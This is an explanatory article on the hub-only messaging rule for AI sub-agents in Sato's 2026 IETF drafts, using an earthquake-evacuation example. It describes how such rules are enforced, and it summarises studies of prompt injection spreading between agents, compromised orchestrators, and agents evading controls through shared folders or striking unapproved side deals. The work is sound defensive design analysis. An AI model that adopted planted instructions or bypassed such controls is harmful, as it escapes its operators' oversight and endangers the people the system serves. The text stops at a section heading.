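# Hub-only communication for AI sub-agents, and when an operator may override it

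## Orchestrators, sub-agents and who may talk to whom

Hub-only communication is a rule for systems in which one AI agent, the orchestrator, creates and directs several others, the sub-agents. The orchestrator may exchange messages with each sub-agent it has created, but the sub-agents may not exchange messages with one another. If one sub-agent learns something that another needs, it has to send the information through the orchestrator. The people who run the system, its operators, sometimes have reason to let two sub-agents talk directly. A declared exception that allows this is called an override.

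An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The software gives the model a task and a list of functions it can call, such as searching a database, running a program or sending a message. When the model's output names a function, the software runs it and adds the result to the agent's context, which is the text the model works from. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Apart from what the model learned in training, the only information available to an agent is what somebody puts in its context or a tool adds to it.

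An agent creates another agent by making an ordinary function call. An agent that does this to divide up a task is an orchestrator, or hub, and the agents it creates are its sub-agents, or specialists. The call includes a description of one part of the task, a list of tools and usually some limits on time and computing. The software then starts a new session with its own context. When the sub-agent returns a result, it appears in the orchestrator's context as text. By default, a sub-agent cannot see the orchestrator's other work or its other sub-agents, called siblings.

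Orchestrators also give sub-agents credentials, often carelessly. Notes from a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, record Karthik Rampalli describing sub-agents that act on their orchestrator's credentials. To an outside service, every request then appears to come from the orchestrator. *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes instead that each agent carry its own mandate, a signed credential stating what it may do, and that a sub-agent's mandate cover strictly less than its creator's. A spawn record, signed when the agent is created, lists the agent's limits, including whether the hub-only rule binds it, which it does unless someone specifies otherwise. Agents that already existed and only receive work from the orchestrator get no spawn record.

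### An evacuation with five districts

*The Agent Orchestration Protocol (AOP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a companion to the delegation draft, uses the example of an earthquake in a region with three districts. A human incident commander tells the regional emergency management agency's AI system to coordinate evacuation routes, allocate shelter places, and report to regional command every 15 minutes. One orchestrator creates an agent for each district, and the district agents work in parallel, each handling routes first, then shelters, then reports. Suppose there were five districts instead, and Districts 2 and 3 shared roads.

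The five district agents usually don't need to communicate with each other. District 5's agent, for example, doesn't need District 1's shelter count. But if the agents for Districts 2 and 3 both send their buses over the same two-lane bridge at eight o'clock, each plan may work on its own but together they would cause a traffic jam. Under the hub-only rule, the orchestrator is responsible for noticing this conflict.

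### Counting the links

A communication network can be drawn with a point for each agent and a line between any two agents that may exchange messages. Under the hub-only rule, the agents in the evacuation form a star, with the orchestrator in the middle and a line to each of the 5 district sub-agents. If every agent may message every other agent, the six agents form a full mesh with 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 lines, of which 5 join the orchestrator to a district sub-agent and 10 join siblings.

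With *n* specialists, a star has *n* links and a full mesh has *n*(*n* + 1)/2, of which *n*(*n* − 1)/2 join siblings. The number of sibling links therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of specialists. Another of Sato's examples is a travel itinerary with eight suppliers and one agent for each. A star would have 8 links and a mesh 36, 28 of them between siblings.

Many arrangements are possible between the star and the mesh. For example, letting Districts 2 and 3 talk to each other adds one line to the star, for 6 in all. A direct channel is permission for one sub-agent to send messages to one sibling without going through the orchestrator, so two-way traffic on that line needs two direct channels. Without them, a message from District 2 to District 3 takes two hops, and if the orchestrator stops working, the districts can't reach each other.

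Sub-agents can have their own sub-agents, which turns the star into a tree. In Sato's version of the evacuation, each district agent creates a simulation agent to model traffic. If its model disagrees with live sensor data, a simulation agent cannot call the top-level orchestrator directly. It alerts its district agent, and the alert moves up one level at a time until it reaches someone with authority to change the plan, in the last resort the incident commander. Sato attributes this restriction to the hub-only setting. This reading is slightly wider than the rule in the delegation draft, which bars messages between siblings but does not mention skipping levels.

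### Who decides what

Five parties matter in what follows, and only some of them are people.

| Role | In the evacuation | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The emergency management agency | Which agents run, and under what policies |
| Human principal | The incident commander | What the task is, and whether to renew an agent's authority after a serious breach |
| Orchestrator | The coordinating agent | How to divide the task, which sub-agents to create, what to pass on to whom |
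| Sub-agents | The five district agents | How to do their own part within their limits |
| Enforcer | Software outside the agents | Whether a particular action may go ahead under the policies |

The operator and the human principal are easy to confuse, and in a small deployment they may be the same person. Sato's orchestration draft nearly merges them by defining the party at the top as a "human or operator entity". The delegation draft gives them different powers over restarting an agent that the enforcer has shut down. If the agent had tried to act outside its scope, the human principal has to reauthorise it, and the operator's approval is not enough. If the operator had stopped the agent by choice, the operator may restart it alone, but must notify the human principal (within 300 seconds, by default), who can cancel the restart. Sato confusingly calls an operator's decision to stop an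 agent an "Operator Override", but this is unrelated to overrides of the hub-only rule.

In a draft on the enforcer's cryptographic identity, Sato describes the enforcer as the component that evaluates policies and writes every change of state to a signed log that nobody can edit without detection. An investigator can reconstruct events from this log. Agents can change governed objects only through the enforcer, which does no planning. Sato calls the enforcer the Governing Enforcement Component (GEC) and the log the Governance Audit Record, shortened here to "audit record".

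For coordination, the orchestrator is the hub, even though messages pass through the enforcer on their way to it. The enforcer can determine whether District 2's agent may send the orchestrator a message, but the orchestrator decides whether District 3 should hear about the bridge. The orchestrator is a language model and can get that decision wrong.

### Three strengths of the same rule

"Sub-agents may not talk to each other" can describe three quite different arrangements, and it matters a good deal which one a system has.

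The hub-only rule can be an instruction in a prompt. District 2's agent has a messaging tool that could reach the other sub-agents, and its prompt tells it not to use the tool that way. Whether the rule holds then depends on the model. It might break the rule if it reads a document with a conflicting instruction or faces a plausible emergency, which is common in an evacuation.

The software can enforce hub-only communication by starting District 2's agent without any tool for addressing District 3's. This is much firmer than an instruction in the prompt, because the model cannot call a tool that does not exist, however good its reasons. But the agents' other tools may still let them communicate. If both can write to the same folder, they can use it to exchange messages, whatever the folder was intended for.

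The restriction can also be a check by the enforcer. When an agent tries to message a sibling, software outside the agent looks up whether this sender may write to this recipient. If not, it refuses the call and logs the attempt. The log is useful because removing the messaging tool instead would leave no record of when an agent would have used it. A check also makes narrow exceptions practical, because the operator can open one channel for one pair of agents and leave the rest shut.

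These arrangements also differ in who can undo them. An orchestrator typically writes its sub-agents' prompts and often picks their tools, so a confused or compromised orchestrator could omit a prompt rule or hand out a messaging tool when it creates a sub-agent. The operator controls an enforcer's policies. Sato combines the tool list with the check. Its spawn record holds both the permitted tools and the hub-only setting, and the enforcer applies them while the sub-agent runs, treating anything an agent claims about its own authority as untrusted. Even the operator must not remove Sato's baseline, which includes a policy that keeps agents away from their siblings' protected objects.

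### Permit and forbid

An enforcer needs rules that software can evaluate without interpretation. Sato uses Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS reports on its open-source blog that Cedar's developers verified it formally with theorem provers and test the working code against the proven specification. It also lists Cloudflare and MongoDB among the adopters. This is good evidence about the engine but not about any particular set of policies, since a sound engine will also apply a bad policy exactly as written.

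A request to Cedar has four parts: the principal (the person or software agent acting), the action, the resource and the context. Each policy is either a permit or a forbid, and may have "when" or "unless" conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit matches it and no forbid does. Otherwise it denies the request, regardless of the order in which the policies were written.

Here is a simple hub-only rule for the evacuation in Cedar:

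```
permit (
  principal in Group::"district-agents",
  action == Action::"SendMessage",
  resource
);

forbid (
  principal in Group::"district-agents",
  action == Action::"SendMessage",
  resource
)
unless { resource == Agent::"orchestrator" };
```

The permit lets district agents send messages to anyone, and the forbid blocks messages to everyone except the orchestrator. An operator could get the same result with a single permit for messages to the orchestrator, since everything else is denied by default.

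The two versions give identical answers until somebody edits the policies. If an engineer later adds a broad permit letting all agents message each other, perhaps for debugging, all 10 sibling links open at once under the single-permit version but stay shut under the version with the forbid. The forbid also blocks deliberate exceptions. A narrow permit for District 2 to message District 3 has no effect while the forbid stands, so the operator has to write the exception into the "unless" clause. This is arguably the right behavior, but it means that adding a permit does not by itself guarantee that a channel is open.

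Sato's design uses both approaches. Direct messages need an explicit permit. A forbid blocks reading or changing a sibling's protected objects unless the system has verified a grant of access and the audit record already contains that grant. Sato writes that such access needs a permit "satisfying the unless clause", which is imprecise because a permit cannot satisfy an "unless" clause. The system must supply both facts to lift the forbid, and the access still needs a matching permit.

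The design allows new governed objects to be created by default, so the system doesn't refuse everything its policies leave out. The designer of an object type may add rules against creating objects of that type. An implementer working in Cedar would need a standing permit to allow creation by default.

### Where the written rule comes from

Sending all communication through a coordinator is a common design pattern, and developers can end up with it without adopting any rule. If the only relevant tool creates a sub-agent and waits for its answer, the result is a star network. Sato names LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen as existing frameworks that can create sub-agents, and argues that showing afterwards who authorised what is harder than creating them.

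The explicit hub-only rule dates from June 2026. Sato, who works at MyAuberge, which runs a small hotel and a farm in Nagano, Japan, posted the first version of the delegation draft on 24 May and marked it as informational. By 9 June Sato was aiming for the standards track, but the draft still had no hub-only rule. The rule was developed in an internal discussion record of 19 June, and Sato published it in version -03 on 30 June. That version had bracketed notes in place of several sections, including the one on the forbid policy, which part of the hub-only rule depends on. On 4 September Sato posted version -04, which restored the missing text and fixed a contradiction in the conditions for an override. Version -05 followed three days later, changed only references to other documents, and was still the latest version on the IETF's document tracker on 11 November.

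The rule is not a standard. An Internet-Draft is a working document that expires after six months unless a new version replaces it; version -05 expires on 7 March 2027. The "Standards Track" label on the draft's cover is the status the author hopes it will reach. The delegation draft is an individual submission that no IETF working group has taken up. Sato had a five-minute slot at the July meeting, in the group that works on identity for software workloads, but it was for two related drafts, on mandates and on the enforcer's identity. The IETF notes summarise the talk and record no discussion of it. After another proposal on agent identity in the same session, the chair said a call for adoption would come soon.

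It is unclear whether anyone runs the hub-only rule in Sato's form. Sato wrote in the slides for the July talk, *Mandate JWT & Cross-Principal Transaction ID (XPID)*, that a reference implementation "exists today", but the slides are about mandates and the ceilings that operators set on them. They do not mention hub-only routing or link to any code. The delegation draft has no section on implementation status either. It seems safest to treat the draft as one author's detailed design, which readers can check for internal consistency but not yet against a record of use.

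## How routing through the hub limits coordination risk

The hub-only rule removes the direct links between sibling agents (10 in the five-district evacuation), so a bad message has fewer places to go. Any information that one district needs from another must pass through the orchestrator, which can check it, correct it or decline to send it on. Enforcing the rule is enough to remove the links, but the checking depends on what the orchestrator does with the messages it receives. If it copies each report straight into the next agent's prompt, the reports go unchecked even though they pass through the hub.

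No one seems to have measured the effect of Sato's own rule, but several groups have compared teams of agents connected as stars, meshes and other shapes. Their results suggest that checking accounts for most of the reduction in ordinary mistakes, while removing links helps mainly against problems that spread from agent to agent.

### A sibling's mistake accepted as fact

Suppose District 2's agent misreads a road report and concludes that the bridge is closed. It tells District 3's agent over a direct channel, and that agent reroutes its buses. The claim arrives in District 3's context as plain text, with nothing to show that it was a guess. District 3's agent then mentions the closed bridge in its own report, so the orchestrator has two reports of a closure that look independent but come from the same misreading. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey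 of agent teams, warn that an invented fact or a wrong tool call can spread like this through later rounds and hide where the failure began.

Under the hub-only rule, the orchestrator gets the claim before District 3's agent does. It can ask District 2's agent for its source, compare the claim with traffic sensor data or other districts' reports, or pass it on marked as unconfirmed. District 3's agent could ask some of the same questions, but it normally sees only its own part of the work.

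Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how much this kind of checking helps. The version of April 2026 covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a set of tasks and a way of organising the agents. The nine models were all from 2025 or slightly before, in the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families. The six sets of tasks covered financial analysis, web research, office work, crafting items in Minecraft, fixing software bugs and working at a command line. Prompts, tools and computing budgets stayed the same throughout. The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

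- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Decentralised:** three agents with no orchestrator debate for three rounds, each able to message every other.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three sub-agents for up to five rounds and cross-checks their work before combining it. The sub-agents cannot message each other.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the sub-agents, which can also send each other a limited number of messages.

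The centralised team is close to the hub-only rule, and the hybrid team is close to hub-only with some overrides. These are the averages across all the tasks:

| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Coordination overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
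| Coordination failures | none possible | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Overhead here means extra reasoning turns. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralised team 27.7, which is 285% more.

Kim and colleagues define two measures of error amplification. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, or (1 − *P*<sub>team</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>single</sub>), where *P* is the success rate. From the averages in the table, this comes to 1.18 for independent teams, 1.03 for hybrid, 1.01 for centralised and 0.98 for decentralised. (The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than its own averages imply.) Trace-level amplification is an estimate, from the logs of each run, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factor of 17.2 is a trace-level figure, so it does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often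 as one agent, which would be impossible because one agent already failed 53.4% of the time.

The trace-level measure is hard to interpret. Independent agents score worst on it, even though they don't coordinate and the paper records no coordination failures for them. When the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, trace-level amplification had no significant effect on success (*p* = 0.658). The success rates and the counts of particular errors are better evidence.

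The results still point to checking as the explanation. Neither independent nor centralised teams have links between siblings, so the number of sibling links cannot explain why centralised teams succeeded 9 percentage points more often. Independent teams left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams, and their contradiction rate was 16.8%, compared with 9.1%. The orchestrator also divides up the task and sends agents back for further rounds, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. But decentralised teams, which have every possible sibling link, also did much better than independent ones, when they should have done worst if those links were the main source of error. Kim and colleagues credit the debate rounds, in which agents challenge each other's answers.

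The hybrid results are probably the best argument for making hub-only the default. When sub-agents could message each other as well as the hub, coordination failures such as misread messages and clashing assignments rose from 1.8% to 12.4%, and turns rose from 27.7 to 44.3. Success fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested three newer models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3, on web research, and hybrid teams did worse than centralised ones with two of the models and tied with the third.

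These averages hide large differences between tasks. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis but 50.3% worse on Minecraft crafting, where each step depends on the one before. Decentralised teams beat centralised ones on web research and office work. On web research, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents also did better than a strong orchestrator with weak ones in all three model families, which suggests that the hub's quality is not what matters most there.

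*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) helps explain when a hub can catch mistakes. In tests with deliberately faulty agents, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, accuracy fell by about 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in chains. The researchers attribute the advantage of hierarchies to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same sub-task. The evacuation orchestrator usually gets only one report on District 2's roads, from District 2's agent, so it needs to check that report against another source.

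### A hostile instruction passed from agent to agent

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or document that a model may mistake for an instruction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading infection" for malicious instructions that spread between agents through messages or handoffs. If District 4's agent reads a tampered page, it may put the planted instruction in its next message, and the agent that receives it may pass it on.

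Proof of identity doesn't solve this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the compromised agent relays the instruction through its normal interface. District 3 can verify the signature and correctly conclude that the message came from District 4's agent, even though that agent is compromised.

Removing links between agents helps because agents that read hostile goals often adopt them. In experiments for *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), researchers planted such goals in items that AI assistants shared with one another. Among assistants that read an infected item, the proportion that adopted its goal ranged from 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The spread was limited by how often assistants came across infected items. In groups of 30, infections grew roughly linearly, by about one new agent every two time steps.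 A rule about messages would not cover these shared items, but the same reasoning applies to messages. *Topology Matters* (2025) cites earlier work in which fully connected networks were particularly vulnerable.

Much depends on how the hub behaves, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose every agent in the evacuation, including the orchestrator, adopts what it reads 69% of the time.

- If District 4's agent messages its four siblings directly, it infects 4 × 0.69 ≈ 2.8 of them on average.
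- If it can reach them only through an orchestrator that, once infected, repeats everything to everyone, the average is 0.69 × 2.8 ≈ 1.9.
- If the orchestrator passes the message only to the one district that needs it, the average is 0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.5.

If a model adopts everything it reads, an orchestrator that repeats every message adds a step without protecting any agent. Most of the benefit in this example comes from the orchestrator choosing which agents need each message.

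Real hubs do pass on hostile instructions. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested attacks on a system of six agents. Instructions aimed at the orchestrator through the user interface succeeded 19% of the time. Attacks that worked by manipulating the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time, almost as often as instructions passed between agents (31%), and did the most damage per success.

*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of robots that used language models as planners. In one arrangement, the robots talked directly to each other. In a second, they received a central plan and then talked directly. In the third, which is the closest to hub-only communication, they sent feedback to a central planner, which then revised each robot's assignment. False claims led to unsafe actions in all three. In the third arrangement, they triggered 88.3%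 of the unsafe actions the researchers had defined for the tasks. With direct talks, the first robot endorsed the false claim 96.7% of the time, and every endorsed claim had an effect. These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the arrangements, but the central planner clearly offered no reliable protection.

Huang and colleagues added a separate gate that checks a claim's source and supporting evidence before another part of the system may use it. Violations fell from 70.0% to 36.6%. This is fairly direct evidence that checking what a message claims matters more than controlling its route, though just over half of the violations remained.

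The choice of model may matter more than either. On 100 harmful browser tasks in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), a star was by far the riskiest arrangement for Qwen3-VL, at 37% on one of the paper's risk measures. GPT-5.4 did not exceed 3% in any arrangement. A star can be worse than other arrangements because, as *BlindGuard* (2025) explains, one compromised outer agent can send misleading content to the centre, which then distributes it to everyone.

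### Two agents changing the same thing

The agents for Districts 2 and 3 each see 60 free places at a shared shelter, and each books 40. Neither has made a mistake, given what it knew, but 20 people will arrive at a full shelter. The clash over the bridge is similar, except that there is no booking list for roads.

An orchestrator can prevent this by giving one agent sole charge of the shelter when it divides the task, or by comparing the plans before anyone acts on them. Removing the sibling links does not prevent the problem by itself, and it makes the problem harder for the two agents to notice, since District 2's agent can no longer mention that it is about to book 40 places.

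Sato handles most such conflicts with locks and a ban on touching a sibling's protected objects. If two agents each hold a lock the other needs, neither can continue, so the cluster coordinator, which manages a group of agent sessions, must suspend both at once and ask a human to decide. Agents also cannot give computing budget to a sibling. They must ask the coordinator, which checks the policies and issues new mandates to both agents if it approves.

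These controls would work equally well if sibling agents could talk freely, because they restrict what agents do to objects. They also have gaps. The draft leaves objects outside the protected zone to the operator's own policies. A public bridge may not be an object in the system at all, and then the conflict would be found only if the orchestrator compared the two plans.

*COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a coordinator helps in two simulated worlds. In the main one, MA-Crafter, agents collect resources and make tools. Wood is worth 1 point and needs one agent, while a diamond is worth 80 and needs three agents with the right tools, all collecting at the same moment. Each run limits real time as well as steps, so agents that spend time talking have less time to act.

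The researchers compared agents working alone, agents with a leader that messages the others and waits for their replies, and agents that speak in turn with everyone listening. They called this last arrangement a chain, although it is the closest of the three to open discussion among siblings. They used three models and teams of three and six in both worlds, for 36 settings with five runs each. The average scores in MA-Crafter were:

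| Team | Alone | Leader | Speaking in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × GPT-5.4-mini | 146.8 | 39.4 | 29.4 |
| 3 × Llama-4-Scout | 30.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| 3 × GPT-5.4 | 809.0 | 266.8 | 181.6 |
| 6 × GPT-5.4-mini | 86.8 | 141.8 | 27.4 |
| 6 × Llama-4-Scout | 32.6 | 50.8 | 19.8 |
| 6 × GPT-5.4 | 691.4 | 230.4 | 34.6 |

A leader helped only the larger teams of weaker models. GPT-5.4 agents did far better without one, which suggests that they could plan well enough for coordination to hurt more than it helped. When the leaderless GPT-5.4 team grew from three agents to six, its score fell by about 15%. Yang and colleagues blame competition for the same resources, which is the coordination risk at issue here, but the scores varied so much between runs (the standard deviations were 406 and 304) that the drop could easily be due to chance.

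Teams with a leader beat teams that spoke in turn in all six rows. Much of the gap comes from time, because speaking in turn forces everyone to wait, and those teams completed far fewer steps. The teams that spoke in turn scored more points per step in three of the six rows, so the result is not clear evidence that hubs work better than sibling messages. The experiment also provides little evidence about narrow exceptions, since a direct channel between two districts would not make the other three wait. Results were mixed in the other world, where agents push heavy blocks together. With a leader, six GPT-5.4 agents got their best score (6, against 1 for either alternative) and six GPT-5.4-mini agents got their worst (0, against 3).

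### A plan nobody assigned

Agents that communicate directly can also cause problems by agreeing with each other. Suppose District 3's agent offers to take District 2's overflow evacuees if District 2 keeps its buses off the bridge until nine, and District 2's agent accepts. Each agent has the authority to make its promise, and the deal may even be a good one. But the orchestrator is still allocating shelter places on the old plan, and the incident commander has approved neither the delay nor the transfer.

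If the offer has to go through the orchestrator, the orchestrator can reject it, or accept it and adjust the plans for all five districts. This only works if the orchestrator recognises that an offer is being made. "We have 200 spare places" and "we can wait until nine" look like ordinary status reports when they arrive separately.

Sato adds a second limit, set in the spawn record, on how far a sub-agent may depart from its assigned plan. By default, it may not depart from the plan at all. An operator can allow changes within declared bounds, provided the agent reports those changes, or full freedom to replan with the reasons recorded. Under the default, District 2's agent would break its own limits by acting on the deal, however it heard about it.

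Language models can converge on something that nobody chose. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), agents played a naming game, trying to settle on a shared name for something through repeated encounters. The network's shape affected how they converged, and in a few cases it changed which name won or whether they agreed at all. The most efficient way to steer the result was to put stubborn agents in the best-connected positions, so a hub can also impose a convention on everyone. But agreeing on a name is very different from redirecting evacuees, and the study doesn't show how often agents at work make plans of their own, so the case for the hub here rests mostly on the argument.

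### The draft's three reasons

Sato gives three reasons for the hub-only rule, which overlap only partly with these four risks.

One argument for the hub is that two agents could bypass the enforcer by opening a private connection that it cannot see. But the draft's override allows direct messages under a specific permit, with an entry in the audit record before the first one. If the enforcer can govern that channel, this argument alone gives no reason to prefer the hub over a direct channel that the enforcer checks.

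Another reason concerns the mission's status record, a live account of progress that the enforcer maintains. Sato argues that direct communication would change the state of the mission without the record showing it. Taken literally, this conflicts with the rest of the design, in which agents can change governed objects only through the enforcer. A message between siblings can change an agent's intentions but not a governed object. After the deal over the bridge, the record would still show District 2's buses leaving at eight until somebody updated it. This is a real problem, but it also arises when an agent changes its mind after reading a traffic sensor. Routing through the hub makes it more likely that the orchestrator hears about the change in time. A duty to report any change of plan would address both cases.

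The remaining reason is that siblings don't need to talk, because the system already passes data between them according to the task's declared dependencies. When an orchestrator divides a task, it can mark parts as sequential, parallel or conditional. If shelter planning depends on the routes, the system passes the finished routes to the agent planning the shelters. This argument is good for work that people understand well in advance, such as a travel booking in which the hotel needs the flight's arrival time.

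This argument assumes that somebody foresaw the dependency. A sensible planner would probably mark the five districts as parallel, since each has its own roads and shelters. The dependency between Districts 2 and 3 appears only when both agents choose the same bridge, or when an aftershock closes the other crossing. The declared dependencies then pass no information between the two agents, so the orchestrator has to notice the conflict and revise the plan. The argument is therefore weakest in fast-changing situations, where operators are most likely to want an exception.

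Sato gives three reasons for routing coordination through the hub: it can be evaluated against policy, recorded, and kept away from siblings' protected objects. None of these reasons concerns whether a message is true. A policy engine can establish that District 2's agent may report on the bridge, but not that the bridge is closed. The rule lets the orchestrator check whether a report is true but does not require it to, so an operator who wants reports checked has to build that step separately.

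## How a runtime enforces the hub-only rule

In Sato's design, the enforcer checks a sub-agent's spawn record. If the record marks the agent as hub-only, the enforcer blocks any direct message from that agent to another sub-agent. A separate policy keeps agents from reading or changing their siblings' protected objects.

The first of these controls depends on the spawn record being correct, and this is the draft's weakest point. The procedure for issuing the record checks the new agent's tools, its permitted actions and how many levels of agents may exist below it, but not the hub-only setting.

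### Creating District 2's agent

The evacuation orchestrator cannot start a sub-agent by itself. It has to call one of the enforcer's functions, `gec.spawnSubAgent()`. Sato sets out seven steps from this request to the assignment of a task:

1. The orchestrator sends the request, including the limits it proposes for the new agent.
2. The enforcer compares the requested tools with the orchestrator's own. If the orchestrator has asked for a tool it does not have, the enforcer refuses the request and logs the excess tools.
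3. The enforcer checks the limit on further levels of sub-agents, which must be lower for the new agent than for the orchestrator.
4. The enforcer checks that the orchestrator itself holds every action it wants to grant.
5. The enforcer gives the new agent an identity that lasts only as long as its session. It also derives a second identifier from the orchestrator's identifier and the spawn record's number, so that an investigator can trace the agent back to its creator.
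6. The enforcer completes and signs the spawn record, and logs the agent's creation in the audit record.
7. The enforcer notifies the orchestrator, which then assigns the agent its task.

The enforcer must run the checks in Steps 2 to 4 and issue the record as one uninterruptible operation. Otherwise, the orchestrator could lose access to a tool just after the check, and the new agent would receive it anyway. The agent may not start work until the audit record contains the entry from Step 6.

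The two drafts differ on Step 7. In Sato's orchestration draft, the enforcer issues the assignment instead of the orchestrator. The orchestrator first submits a statement of the outcome it expects, and the enforcer checks that this outcome is within the new agent's limits. The enforcer then signs an assignment that includes a copy of the hub-only setting, and must reject the assignment if the copy differs from the spawn record. This version seems better because the orchestrator cannot change the setting between the two documents. But it requires an extra exchange with the enforcer for every sub-agent, and Sato leaves open whether the enforcer should be able to process several at once.

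### What the spawn record contains

Part of the record for District 2's agent might look like this (the field names are Sato's, but the values are invented):

```
{
  "hub_only": true,
  "can_decompose": true,
  "max_spawn_depth": 1,
  "scope_constraints": {
    "tool_subset": ["road_map", "traffic_model", "send_message"],
    "cedar_action_subset": ["ReadSovereignObject",
                            "WriteSovereignObject",
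                            "SpawnSubAgent"],
    "so_type_scope": ["EvacuationRoute", "ShelterBooking"]
  }
}
```

The runtime limits the agent's tools and its actions separately. `tool_subset` lists the functions it can call, while `cedar_action_subset` lists what it may do to the objects the enforcer governs. An agent with a tool for editing routes still needs permission to write to a particular route plan.

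Sato requires the enforcer to check the tool list each time an agent calls `gec.transition()`, the function that changes governed objects. A web search changes no governed object, so it might never trigger this check. An implementer would be wise to also apply the list in the software that runs the tools.

An agent that creates sub-agents becomes a hub itself, and the next two fields control this. `can_decompose` determines whether an agent may create sub-agents, and is false by default. `max_spawn_depth` limits how many levels may exist below it. An agent must give its sub-agents a value at least one lower than its own, and an agent with 0 cannot create any. In the version of the evacuation where district agents create simulation agents, the simulation agents have 0, so the district agents need at least 1 and the top orchestrator at least 2.

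The delegation draft doesn't make clear where the top orchestrator gets its limit. It defines the limit only as a field in a spawn record, which the top orchestrator may not have because it is the first agent in the tree. In the orchestration draft, Sato refers to a spawn record that the operator configures for the top orchestrator, which would supply the limit.

The depth limit does not restrict how many sub-agents an agent can create at each level. District 2's agent could stay within a limit of 1 and still create a thousand simulation agents. Sato acknowledges that a compromised orchestrator could overwhelm the system this way, and recommends that operators set their own rate limits until a later version specifies some.

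The drafts also use different names for the same refusal. If an agent with a depth of 0 tries to create another agent, the delegation draft calls for the error `SPAWN_DEPTH_ZERO_VIOLATION` and the orchestration draft for `SPAWN_DEPTH_EXCEEDED`. An alert that matches only one name will miss the other.

### Authority can only shrink

Step 4 applies what Sato calls the narrowing property, or INV-4: an agent may put an action into another agent's mandate only if it holds that action itself. If District 2's agent cannot open a shelter, it cannot authorise a simulation agent to open one. The enforcer must apply this rule when it issues a mandate, not just when the agent tries to act. Otherwise an agent could hold a mandate it should never have received, and a later policy mistake might make that mandate usable.

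Sato claims that this prevents "confused deputy" attacks, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful program to misuse its authority. The claim is too strong because, although the rule stops District 2's agent from receiving extra powers, the agent can still send a false report that leads the orchestrator to misuse its wider powers. Hub-only routing arguably makes false reports a more important problem, since every report goes to the agent with the most authority.

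The narrowing rule also adds a useful barrier to direct messages, although Sato does not point this out. Sending a message straight to another sub-agent is a separate action, `DirectSubAgentComm`. If the operator leaves that action out of the orchestrator's mandate, neither the orchestrator nor any agent below it can grant it.

Sato does not settle how much authority an agent can delegate. Some passages require a sub-agent's authority to be a "subset" of its creator's, which could be all of it, while others require a "strict subset", which must leave something out. Suppose District 2's agent has only two tools, a road map and a traffic model, and its simulation agent needs both. District 2's agent can pass on both if any subset is allowed, but only one if the subset must be strict. If the strict rule applies to actions, an agent with *k* actions can have at most *k* − 1 levels of sub-agents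 below it that can still do anything.

Sato probably intends "strict" for actions, since the glossary, the spawn record and Step 4 all use the word, although the formal statement of INV-4 does not. This requirement may add little burden in practice, because an orchestrator usually holds actions, such as creating agents, that its lowest-level sub-agents don't need.

For tools, the looser reading, which lets an orchestrator pass on all of its own tools, makes more sense. Step 2 requires a strict subset, but under the same step the enforcer refuses only requests that are not a subset. The log entry for a refusal must list the tools that the orchestrator requested but does not have, and that list would be empty if the orchestrator had asked to pass on exactly its own tools.

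Neither reading lets a sub-agent exceed its creator's authority, so the main guarantee holds either way. But one enforcer could allow a request that another, built from the same draft, would deny.

### The missing check

Sub-agents inherit the hub-only setting from the agent that creates them. If District 2's agent is hub-only, every agent it creates must be hub-only too, unless the exception for cluster coordinators in the override rules applies. Without this inheritance, District 2's agent could create a sub-agent that isn't hub-only and have it message District 3 directly.

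None of the seven steps checks this. An implementer who followed only those steps could issue an unrestricted record to a sub-agent of a hub-only agent. Sato requires the enforcer to reject such a record (HUB-04), but puts that requirement in the rules on overrides and does not connect it to the procedure.

Step 1 also leaves `hub_only` out of the values that a request must include, so it is not obvious how an orchestrator would ask for anything other than the default. This looks like an oversight, because Sato includes the setting when describing the same function call in the orchestration draft. The delegation draft also has the enforcer run a policy check before creating an agent, and the check's input includes `requested_hub_only`. But Sato provides no policy that uses this value, and the seven steps do not mention the check.

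The number of checks is also unclear. Sato writes that the enforcer must complete "all five validation steps" in one place and Steps 1 to 4 in another.

To fix this, the enforcer should also compare the requested setting with the creator's own, alongside Steps 2 to 4. If the request leaves the setting out, the enforcer should use `true`. If the request sets it to `false` and the creator is hub-only, the enforcer should refuse unless the conditions for an override are met. This comparison needs to happen in the same uninterruptible operation as the other checks.

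### Refusing a direct message

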